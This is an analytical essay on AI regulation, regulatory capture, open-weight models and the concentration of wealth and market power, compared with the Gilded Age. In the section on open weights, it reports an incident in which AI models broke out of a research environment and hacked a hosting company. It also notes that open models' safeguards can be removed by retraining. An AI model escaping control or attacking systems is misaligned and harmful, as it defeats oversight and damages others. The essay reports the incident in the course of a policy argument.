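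Amodei's count may soon be out of date. Both thresholds are fixed numbers, so more companies will cross them as compute gets cheaper and AI revenues grow. The state's technology department must also advise legislators every year on whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Legislators could change the definitions to exempt more newcomers or to cover more of them.

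A company just above the line would also have the same duties as Anthropic with less than 1% of the revenue. Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

Still, SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture. It requires fairly little, and most of its requirements fall on the companies that are already ahead. But Kamath asked about regulation in general, and a good threshold in one law doesn't answer his question.

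### Other routes to capture

A revenue threshold protects newcomers from compliance costs while they are small, but it has much less effect on who writes the rules or what they require.

Leading companies may, for instance, get their own practices written into law. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier company. Such a law would change little at Anthropic, but a rival would have to reorganise. There is nothing sinister about this, and it would look worse if Amodei recommended rules that his own company refused to follow. But a company with a different and perhaps better approach to safety might have to comply with a law designed around a competitor's approach.

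Amodei also likes an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It would probably understand the technology better than a government department would, but its biggest members would have the most money and staff to influence it.

Another problem is that antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so frontier companies that want to slow down together may need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big companies' request for one "a ruse". An agreement to slow down for safety can look a lot like a cartel, and the leading companies are unlikely to include newcomers in the negotiations.

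A federal law can also help big companies by overriding stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei's November plan left states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, which removes much of this objection if he holds to it.

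The most disputed route is a limit on open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough compute can run them. These models can compete with Anthropic's at very low prices. Fortune (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was already accusing Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" in August 2025.

Amodei (2026) answered this charge in July in *Our position on open-weights models*, while American officials were reportedly considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models were "a public good" if they lacked dangerous capabilities. A ban would not have addressed his main worry, that an authoritarian government could use a powerful model for repression or war, because the government could do so without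 publishing the weights.

But Amodei does support testing open-weight models as they get close to the frontier, and the effect depends on what the test requires. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. If regulators required a model to remain safe even after that, the most capable open models might never pass, and the test would amount to a ban on them. Amodei may be right that some models are too dangerous to publish, but his critics are also right that such a rule would protect Anthropic's business, even if nobody designed it to.

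### The exchange with Gavin Baker

Amodei gave his fullest answer to these critics in August 2026, in an argument with Gavin Baker, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Atreides Management. It began on All-In, a technology podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI "czar". Baker said several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some ...". Baker called this a "maximalist" vision, in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI.

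Baker did not expect it to come true. He joked that Anthropic was a long way from recovering rockets, according to *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, a Chinese account of the exchange (瓦砾村夫, 2026). Sacks called the idea "hubristic".

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the story was "completely false", as quoted in Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. He wrote that whoever told it to Baker was lying. He said the same people would claim that Anthropic had no lasting advantage over its rivals and then that it might be the last company standing. He posted a passage on economic concentration from Amodei's January essay, and said that such concentration was one of Anthropic's biggest worries and that governments should not let any company have so much influence. Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and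 utter nonsense".

Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the claim directly. Kahn, however, reports that Amodei said a tendency to concentrate power is very different from a future with only one or a few companies. That rejects the forecast but does not quite deny that he made it. Still, the claim is second-hand and comes from unnamed people, so it is very weak evidence of what Amodei thinks.

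Baker wrote that serious people in Silicon Valley had believed the rumour because it fitted Amodei's public statements that AI was dangerous, could concentrate economic power and needed careful regulation. He accepted that the dangers might be real and that Amodei was sincere. His better argument was that there were only two ways to respond. Governments could "concentrate it in the hands of a chosen few companies and politicians", or everyone could have AI.

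He preferred the second. He wanted as many AIs as possible to exist, so that at least one was likely to share his values, and he hoped they would keep one another in check as people do. He cited a line about this from Amodei's January essay, but Amodei raises the idea there as an objection and answers it. Amodei argues that AI systems are much less varied than people because companies train them in similar ways, so many of them could fail in the same way at once.

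Amodei replied on X on Saturday 15 August, calling Baker's two options "a false choice". He wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to treat regulation, regulatory capture and the concentration of power as the same thing, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought it depended on the regulation. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people".

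The comparison works up to a point. A judge who has to apply a published law has less personal power than a king, and the same could be true of an AI regulator bound by clear rules. But courts are trusted because they are independent, and a new AI agency would at first have to rely on the companies it regulated for much of its expertise. Baker could reasonably ask how often regulators are at their best, and Amodei had some reason to ask the same thing, given what the Pentagon had done to Anthropic in February.

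He also said that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Besides SB 53, he mentioned SB 1047, an earlier California bill that set a lower threshold, to which Anthropic had objected. He added that Anthropic had asked for tougher government tests of frontier models than of models further behind, and wanted any slowdown to apply only to the very best models. If a law really worked that way, it would be the opposite of regulatory capture, because delaying the leaders would let the followers get closer.

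He then wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power" because of "the extreme implications of the scaling laws". This is the same point as the "natural grain" in his answer to Kamath, but he put it more firmly and did not mention an accident.

The second half of the thread was about Baker's complaint that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei blamed a long-standing "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. Amodei thought advertising would not fix it but "actually curing cancer" would. Baker replied about twenty minutes later. He praised Amodei's tone and agreed about curing cancer, but still thought giving risks and benefits equal weight overemphasized the risks. He did not respond to the points about institutions and compute.

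### Would open weights spread power?

Amodei argues against relying on open-weight models, which he called "nowhere near a sufficient solution". His main argument is that running them still takes compute, so publishing the weights shifts power towards whoever owns the most chips. He thought these were roughly the frontier companies again, "plus maybe hardware providers". The most obvious hardware provider is Nvidia, one of the most vocal supporters of open models.

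This is right about the power Amodei fears most. Running millions of copies of a model takes enormous data centres, and a citizen who has downloaded the same weights cannot match that computing power.

But a supplier has a different kind of power over people who depend on its AI, because it can refuse them service or change the product. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises, this helped to prompt the British government to assess the consequences of losing the best American models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy Anthropic had at around the same time. Under it, the company's product could quietly give worse answers when a user seemed to be training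 a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

Open weights do limit this kind of power. Nobody can withdraw a model that a hospital or a government already has on its own machines, or secretly make it worse. Users who rent chips can also switch from one company to another. How much this helps depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

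Jake Gold, a software engineer, would go much further than allowing open models. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks Amodei to call for a law under which any model a company offers to the public "has to be released as open weights". Such a law would have required Anthropic to publish Fable's weights on the day it came out. Gold believes this would slow AI down, presumably because companies would have less reason to spend billions on a model their rivals could run the next day.

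His law would not cover internal models, so a company could avoid it by keeping its best model to itself and using it for research or trading. The public would then lose access while the company kept the power. Publication is also permanent, so a developer could not take back a published model if somebody found that it could help to make a biological weapon.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, thinks that people like Amodei are wrong about where the danger lies. He calls open-weight models the mildest of the risks, and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company, while it tests a new model or when someone with access makes a mistake. A good example came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Baker wrote that only an open model had been able to deal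 with the attack.

However, the newest dangers will nearly always appear first with the newest models, and the same abilities can still be dangerous when they reach everyone some months later. The incident undermines any policy of watching open models closely while trusting the big companies, but Amodei is not proposing that.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay prompted by a discussion with OpenAI's Sam Altman, makes a more general point against Amodei. It compares concentrating AI for safety to a bloody revolution, which often ends in an authoritarian regime, and warns that we may not reach "a decentralized future via centralized means". Companies and agencies that gain exceptional powers in an emergency may well find reasons to keep them. Amodei's proposals would be less open to this objection if they specified when each power would lapse.

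### Sacks and the November plan

Sacks had written in August that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". He called Amodei's regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would create long waits and handicap the country against China.

Kahn answered that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow plenty of rules. This shows that regulation need not destroy competition, but it doesn't show much about AI, where competing can cost billions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant. Kahn's other example, carmaking, is closer. That industry is both regulated and concentrated, but he doubts that regulation is the main reason for the concentration.

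When Amodei published his November plan for audits, embedded evaluators and government power over training, Sacks again called it "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his explanation that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell only one family of models. He wrote that they would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses were adopting.

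The point about fixed costs is sound, because an audit costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue than it costs Anthropic. The November plan would also require a lot more than SB 53 does, and the expense would burden a company trying to become the sixth or seventh at the frontier.

The point about small custom models is weaker, since Amodei has aimed his proposals at frontier companies, and they would not normally cover a firm adapting a small model. A firm that downloads a near-frontier model and retrains it is the hard case, because legislators would have to decide whether the result is a new model and who should test it. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about these downloadable models. Exempting more to avoid regulatory capture would therefore leave more risk outside Amodei's rules.

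### The case against private control

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, within months of joining. He had helped train some of OpenAI's most advanced models and moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who interviewed him, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon had concluded no company, including Anthropic, could build AI safely while competing with others and with China.

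Coxon's complaint was more about safety than power, but it also has a consequence for power. If competition makes even a careful company reckless, replacing one chief executive with a better one won't help. As Ramkumar noted, it is also hard to accuse Coxon of regulatory capture, because he had left the industry and had little to gain from rules that favoured it.

Coxon wants governments to step in and the leading countries to agree on a coordinated slowdown. But Ramkumar called a deal between the United States and China "a long shot", and said members of Congress could not agree on rules even within their own parties.

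Amodei usually replies to people who would rather not build AI that abstaining "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That is a reason for one company not to stop alone, but it doesn't apply to Coxon's position, which is that everybody should slow down together. Amodei himself called for a slower pace four days after the resignation. He and Coxon still disagree about whether a company can responsibly stay in the race until governments act.

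Political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects to letting Amodei lead the effort at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf writes that technology "bends toward money", and that regulation can change where the money is. This diagnosis differs from Amodei's "natural grain". If Karpf is right, the concentration of power results partly from the rules companies compete under, and different rules could change how concentrated power becomes as well as restrain the winners.

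Karpf wants governments to set those rules, but they have been slow so far. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were still no new laws, only a voluntary accord in which the companies agreed to "self-police".

Eran Shir, the Israeli founder of the technology company Nexar, returned to a question of Kamath's during the Baker exchange, wondering why the people best at training models should also be best at deciding how society uses them. He said he would take Amodei more seriously if Anthropic gave decisions about its models to a public committee of experts and representatives, though he doubted it ever would. A committee would make it matter less whether Amodei was the right person for his position. But somebody would have to choose its members, and they would need to understand new models about as quickly as the company produced them.

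### Public computing and wider ownership

Richard Murphy, a British political economist, thinks regulation is not enough. On his blog, Tax Research UK, he praised Amodei's January essay for its warnings about concentrated power but argued that markets reward "speed, scale, and monopoly". He wants governments to treat AI as infrastructure, like energy or health, with public computing facilities, public control of data, research in the public interest and democratic oversight.

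Public computing would directly address the scarcity that Amodei blames for the concentration. Universities and small companies could train serious models without a frontier company's permission. It would be expensive, since Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. It would also shift power from the companies to the state, which is Amodei's objection to sole government control.

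Konwinski proposes a research commons, between public and private ownership, paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies. He hopes it would let leading scientists do frontier work without having to join a frontier company. He describes the concentration much as Amodei does, as a drift that is happening "not by design", but he blames the incentives of a few organisations and people, where Amodei spoke of an accident. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the biggest companies' budgets, but he thinks scarcity might push its researchers towards cheaper methods. That is possible but hard to rely on. A commons seems more likely to produce independent experts who can check the companies than a rival to them.

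Vlad Tenev, who runs the share-trading company Robinhood, agrees with Amodei that AI is dangerous but says the real problem is an "extreme economic concentration of power" among its Silicon Valley backers. He proposes letting ordinary people invest in AI start-ups. Hoffman (2026), in *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*, remarks that this would be great for Robinhood but thinks Tenev is right about the concentration of wealth.

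His remedy may come too late to do much about the biggest companies. Google was worth $23 billion when it went public in 2004 and about $4 trillion by January 2026, so public shareholders got nearly all of the growth. Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion. For its new shareholders to do as well as Google's, Anthropic would have to grow to around $260 trillion. Small shareholders also have hardly any say in what the company builds, even though they share in the profits.

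Amodei partly agrees with the advocates of public control. In a September interview clip that Rupar (2026) posted, he said the government and the public needed "to have a stake" in the technology, but he immediately gave this as his reason for supporting regulation. To Murphy, a stake would mean public facilities and public purposes, whereas Amodei seems to mean a say in how private companies behave, without changing who owns them.

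### The facts on which they disagree

Evidence could settle much of this argument, though some of it is about values. Sacks thinks safety rules will burden challengers more than the leaders, and Amodei thinks well-designed rules will burden the leaders more. SB 53 has been in force since January, so researchers could ask whether any company has given up on a frontier model, or kept one small, because of the law. If Congress ever requires audits, researchers could learn more from what they cost.

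Baker and Amodei also disagree about what happens when powerful models spread. Baker expects many AIs to balance one another. Amodei expects the owners of compute to keep their advantage, and thinks a few bad models could do more harm than many good ones could prevent. Who is right depends partly on where people run open models, how far those models are behind the frontier, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

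Public control would work only if governments were competent enough to run or supervise frontier AI and restrained enough not to abuse it. Sacks doubts that they are competent enough, and Amodei doubts that a government in sole charge would restrain itself. Coxon's proposal also depends on whether China would slow down if America did, as does much of Amodei's case for building AI at all.

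## How today's concentration compares with the Gilded Age

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared today's personal fortunes with those of the Gilded Age. His remark to Kamath a month later was about companies, and he did not mention the Gilded Age, although one news item reported that he had. The difference between fortunes and companies matters because the largest fortunes have overtaken those of the Gilded Age, but no company that trains AI models controls its market nearly as much as Standard Oil once did.

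### Rockefeller's fortune and Musk's

Amodei compared today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil and the richest industrialist of the period. He put Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of America's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The same share of a $30 trillion economy is $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had nearly $700 billion. According to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), Amodei stressed that most of AI's economic impact was still to come. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

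His 2% is near the top of the usual range. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* gives about 1.5% at Rockefeller's peak. Bloomberg Businessweek reports 1.6%, but it divides everything Rockefeller made in his career by the output of 1937, the year he died. Guinness World Records' *World’s richest man ever John D. Rockefeller had "God-given gift* (2024) puts the equivalent share of the modern economy at $631 billion, a little over 2%. So in a $30 trillion economy, Rockefeller's equivalent fortune would be somewhere between $450 billion and $660 billion.

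Estimates of Musk's wealth vary too. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Fortune Soars Above $600 Billion on New SpaceX Valuation* (2025) put it at $638 billion six weeks before the essay. In late February, Forbes estimated it at $849 billion while Bloomberg's estimate was still below $700 billion, according to Gulf News' *When will Elon Musk’s net worth hit $1 trillion?* (2026). Amodei's claim was therefore right on most combinations of these figures, but only just on some. As recently as July 2025, the economist Paul Krugman wrote in an essay published by the Stone Center that Rockefeller was probably richer than Musk.

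Musk's wealth has since removed most of the doubt. He became the first person worth $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX went public. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Is Nearly a Third of the Way* (2026) put his wealth at $1.32 trillion four days later, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had fallen to $957 billion by 24 June. It passed $1 trillion again in October. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) calculates that he could give everyone on Earth $90 and have $298 billion left, which implies a total of a little over $1 trillion. That is more than 3% of a $30 trillion economy, or about twice The Economist's figure for Rockefeller.

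### Wealth and yearly output

The 2% figure for Rockefeller is his fortune divided by US GDP, which doesn't mean he owned 2% of the American economy. GDP is a flow, the amount a country produces and earns in a year, as the economics blog Noahpinion explains. A fortune is a stock, which someone may have built up over a lifetime. Amodei acknowledges the mismatch in a footnote but thinks the ratio is still a reasonable benchmark.

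The ratio of a person's wealth to GDP is a reasonable rough guide, but share prices can change it sharply while the economy stays the same. In less than a week in June, Musk's fortune went from 2.3% to 4.4% of a $30 trillion economy. The country was not producing noticeably more, and it is hard to believe he had become almost twice as powerful. The ratio also rises for every rich person when property and shares become more expensive relative to incomes, even if nobody's share of the country's wealth has changed.

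A better method is to measure the largest fortunes as a share of all American wealth, as the economist Gabriel Zucman did in figures reported by Common Dreams (2023). In 1913, the Rockefeller, Frick, Carnegie and Baker families held 0.85% of the country's wealth. In Zucman's modern figures, the richest 18 families held 1.35%. He compares 18 families with four because America has many more families now, and 18 is roughly the same fraction of them. The share held by the richest 0.01% rose much less in proportion, from 9% in 1913 to 10% in the modern figures, so the change since the Gilded Age is mostly at the very top.

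Krugman scaled the largest fortunes both ways in June 2026 and concluded that wealth at the very top was much more concentrated than it ever was in the Gilded Age. His data were from 2025, so they predate SpaceX's flotation. American households had roughly $180 trillion in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. Musk's $1 trillion is about 0.55% of that, well over half the share that Zucman's four families had between them.

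So Amodei was right about wealth, and his argument doesn't depend on the flawed ratio. But Musk is not a very good example of what AI has done. Nearly all of his fortune is in Tesla and SpaceX. Some of SpaceX's value reflects expectations about AI, because it bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. But The Economist attributes his power more to cars and rockets.

Anthropic is a better example. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) describes a chart by the financier Steven Rattner that puts the stakes of Anthropic's founders and employees at $433 billion when its shares began trading in November. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had $432 billion between them. However, the $433 billion belongs to about 5,300 people, an average of $82 million each.

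The founders are still far behind Rockefeller. Forbes estimated in January that each had $3.7 billion, about 2% of what the company was worth in its previous funding round. A 2% stake would now be worth around $30 billion, though each founder probably has somewhat less because the company has issued new shares since. Even $30 billion is only 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy, about a fifteenth of Rockefeller's share. AI has made many people extremely rich very quickly, but most of today's largest fortunes came from other industries.

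### Standard Oil and Anthropic

Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. It bought up rival refineries and used its size to get secret discounts from the railways, and within about ten years it refined around 90% of American oil. Factinate's *The 12 Richest People In History* gives the same figure for the company's peak. The federal government sued it in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies.

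By then its share of refining had fallen to about 64%, largely because new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had let other companies enter the market. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies, which did very well. *$55 Billion in Stock Buyback Wealth for Google Oligarchs*, an article on Inequality.org, dates the peak of his fortune to 1918, seven years after the break-up. He was richest after his company had ceased to exist, which is a good reason not to use personal wealth as a measure of corporate power.

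No frontier AI company has a 90% share of any comparable market. The best-known estimates of what businesses spend on access to AI models come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In December 2025, it estimated that Anthropic received 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These estimates are a year old, which is a long time in this market, and the firm has an interest in Anthropic looking successful. Still, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, so it is unlikely to have become a minor player since.

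That revenue is about 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy, while Anthropic's stock market value of $1.5 trillion is equivalent to 5%. Investors are paying mainly for what they think the company will become. The Economist makes a similar point about OpenAI, which had yet to make a profit when it turned ten. At the same age, Ford Motor Company was making about $1 billion a year in today's money.

Amodei's essay suggests what investors may be hoping for. He imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application developers earning about $3 trillion a year. He assumed that the world spends $60 trillion a year on labour, and that a company supplies a quarter of that labour at a fifth of the human price. Anthropic's revenue in August was about 2% of the $3 trillion. His remark to Kamath that a few companies seemed likely to power much of the economy was a forecast, and most of it has yet to come true.

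### An index of concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. If three companies have 30% each and a fourth has 10%, the index is 900 + 900 + 900 + 100, or 2,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred companies with 1% each scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 40% adds 1,600 to the total, while four companies with 10% each add a combined 400.

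Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The market with four companies scores well above that, even though its customers have a real choice.

Based on Menlo's market-share figures, the market for AI models is in almost the same position. Its three leaders alone score 2,770, and the many small companies that share the remaining 12% would add little. But the result depends heavily on the market measured. Analysts generally estimated that Nvidia had at least 80% of AI chip sales in 2025. In cloud computing, where companies rent out computing power, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% in the third quarter of that year.

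| Market | Largest shares | Index (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| US oil refining, about 1880 | Standard Oil 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips, 2025 | Nvidia 80% | 6,400 |
| US oil refining, 1911 | Standard Oil 64% | 4,096 |
| Business spending on AI models, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,410 |

Nvidia, which makes the chips, is therefore the closest thing to Standard Oil in AI. But its share of the world's AI computing power is lower than its share of the chip market, because Google designs its own AI chips and uses many of them itself, and those aren't counted as sales.

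The cloud figure, by contrast, probably understates concentration in AI. Most cloud computing, such as hosting ordinary websites and running company payrolls, has nothing to do with training AI models. The companies that own the largest AI data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, also keep a lot of the capacity for themselves. The score of 1,410 reflects the choice of providers available to an ordinary business renting a server, and is a poor guide to how many organisations could train a frontier model.

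Applications are harder to score because they are so varied. A market for legal AI software divided equally among twenty companies would score only 500, but all twenty might depend on the same three companies' models. The market for consumer chatbots looks far more concentrated, since The Economist credits ChatGPT alone with more than 900 million weekly users.

The scores suggest that the supply chain Amodei described to Kamath has many companies selling applications but very few selling chips. Customers can usually switch to another application, but AI companies have far fewer alternatives to Nvidia.

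### Close rivals and powerful suppliers

The index can also miss important changes. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had 50% of business spending on models in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Those three shares give an index of 2,693, nearly the same as in 2025, even though OpenAI lost almost half its share in those two years and Anthropic more than tripled its own. Standard Oil led American refining for more than thirty years. A market where the leader can lose its place in two years gives customers some protection, even if it always has only three or four serious competitors.

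The products are also close in quality. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The real gap may be larger if, as Amodei told Kamath, some Chinese models do better on well-known tests than on unpublished ones. Even so, anyone with enough compute can run a downloaded model, whereas a refiner three months behind Standard Oil in technology would still have had trouble getting his oil to market at a competitive price.

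Many of those open models are Chinese, which is another difference. Standard Oil had strong foreign competitors, including the Nobel brothers in Russia, but it competed with them mostly in overseas markets, while Chinese AI companies compete for customers in the United States. If the US government did ban their models, Anthropic's position would be more like Standard Oil's.

Anthropic also depends much more on its suppliers than Standard Oil did. Standard Oil was so large that it could demand discounts from the railways, and it built its own pipelines. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it, and Google's models compete with Claude. This dependence makes Anthropic less powerful than its market share suggests. But the index treats Google and Anthropic as independent rivals, so it makes the industry as a whole look more competitive than it is.

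The Economist tried to compare the leaders of 11 waves of American technology over the past 150 years. It chose the five most important people in each wave and ranked them by their companies' revenue, workforce and market value, and by their own wealth and control. Henry Ford came first. Musk was eighth and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg eleventh, both mainly because of their businesses outside AI, while Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were all in the bottom half. The magazine accepts that AI is still at an early stage and that its leaders may be many years from the height of their power.

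The ranking counts a large workforce as a form of power, and Ford scored well partly because his company employed 0.15% of the American population in 1925. That made sense for Ford, who could decide how a great many people lived. But Amodei's main fear is that AI will let a small group no longer need other people's cooperation. A company that could do the work of a million people with a few thousand employees would score low on workforce size just when he would be most worried about it.

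AI companies have grown faster than Gilded Age companies did, and Amodei's other phrase, "almost overnight", is a fair description of their growth. Standard Oil took about ten years to dominate refining. Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023, $350 billion in January 2026 and about $1.5 trillion that November.

### Money and politics

The historian Joshua Zeitz, quoted in AlterNet's *Conservatives have a lot to lose in America's 2nd 'Gilded Age'* (2025), writes that Gilded Age industrialists "enjoyed enormous control over political institutions". The banker J. P. Morgan had so much influence over the financial system that he acted as the country's central bank in the crisis of 1907. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly so that no private banker would have to fill that role again.

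No AI executive has a role like Morgan's, but the very rich again provide a large share of the money in politics. Three hundred billionaires made 19% of political contributions in the 2024 election, according to a New York Times analysis that Krugman cites. Common Dreams reports a slightly lower figure from the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, 16% of total spending, or $2.6 billion out of $15.9 billion. Musk alone spent about $277 million. Krugman writes in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing* that the hyper-wealthy had little direct role in campaign finance as recently as the 2000s.

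These totals include money from every industry, so they support Amodei's fear about wealth more than his fear about AI companies. Google co-founder Sergey Brin is a more relevant case. By October 2026, he had spent $102 million fighting a proposed tax on California's billionaires that could cost him $13 billion, according to a Fortune headline. That is less than 1% of what he stood to lose, so even a small chance of success would make it a good investment. This is roughly what Amodei feared when he wrote that a small group could become rich enough to control government policy.

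Amodei has asked other rich people to behave differently. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes his "pragmatic argument" that billionaires should support a well-designed tax, because otherwise they will "get a bad version designed by a mob". The argument appeals to their self-interest, but Brin's spending suggests that it hasn't persuaded everyone.

### Did the industrialists want to give back?

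Amodei also appeals to conscience, citing the Gilded Age as an example to follow. In a passage quoted by the blogger cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*, he writes that industrialists such as Rockefeller and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie "felt a strong obligation to society at large". He says they believed that society had contributed enormously to their success and that they needed to give back. He thinks this spirit is increasingly missing today.

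Amodei is right that Carnegie and Rockefeller both gave away huge sums, and his contrast with the present has some support. Krugman complains in *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?* that many modern plutocrats show little inclination to give back, and he names Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. But Amodei's account of why the industrialists gave fits Carnegie much better than Rockefeller.

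Rockefeller was a devout Baptist who had given to his church since he was a young clerk, and he believed that his talent for making money came from God. His faith gave him a sense of obligation, but not the belief that society had made him rich. He fought the introduction of a federal income tax, arguing that once a man had lawfully built up a fortune, "the people no longer have any right to share in the earnings" (quoted in Progressive Charlestown, 2017). According to Kurz (2024), he also called monopolisation "the law of God". Levine, in *why is oligarchy everywhere? (part 2)*, credits the family's public service more to later generations, starting with his son.

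Carnegie did believe what Amodei attributes to him. He argued in 1889 that the community had helped to create great fortunes and that their owners should hold them in trust for it, and he supported heavy estate taxes on the rich. But he also violently suppressed unrest among his workers. The historian David Nasaw connects the two in his 2006 biography, *Andrew Carnegie*. He argues that once Carnegie had decided to give his money away, he felt justified in making as much as he could, even by paying his steelworkers less.

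This is an awkward precedent for Amodei, who has pledged to give away most of his fortune and thinks Anthropic has to succeed commercially to do good. He does ask for more than Carnegie's kind of charity, since he writes that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Carnegie gave up the power first when he sold his steel company to Morgan's syndicate in 1901, and he spent the rest of his life giving away the proceeds.

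## Whether chance, economics or choice put a few companies ahead

Amodei's phrase "almost by accident" could refer to the fact that only a few companies lead in AI, that Anthropic is one of them, or that people like Amodei run them. The cost of building AI explains most of why there are so few. Luck had more to do with Anthropic being one of them and with who runs them, though much of what looks like luck was deliberate.

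### Why only a few companies can lead

A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe this in *Concentrating Intelligence* as a classic case of economies of scale, because answering one more question costs very little by comparison. They add that a single model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in software, so its maker can spread the cost of training over many markets.

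*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) expresses the decision to train as a simple condition. Let F be the one-time cost of training, p the price of a unit of use, c the cost of supplying that unit, and U the use the company expects over the model's lifetime, with use in the distant future counting for less. The company trains the model only if

(p − c) × U ≥ F.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and makes $2 on every million words it sells, after running costs. It has to sell 500 trillion words to break even. A rival with a tenth of those sales would lose $900 million on an identical model, even if its engineers were just as good.

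The condition also limits how many companies can survive. If buyers of leading models pay a total of $12 billion above those running costs, they can support at most twelve companies that each spend $1 billion on training, but only four that each spend $3 billion. The real number would be lower, because rivals cut their prices to win customers, which shrinks the $12 billion.

Scaling laws make the problem worse, because a company that spends the same as last year will fall behind rivals that spend more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. It puts the cost of training a leading model in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. Besides the final run, companies also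 pay for researchers and failed experiments.

Rising costs don't have to reduce the number of companies if the market grows faster. Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than the cost of training. Big Technology (2025) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1.4 billion in March 2025, and by August 2026 it was $65 billion, about 46 times as much. At the faster of Epoch's two rates, the cost of a training run would have grown about sixfold over those 17 months. If the rest of the market grew even half as fast as Anthropic's revenue, it could probably support more frontier companies now than in early 2025.

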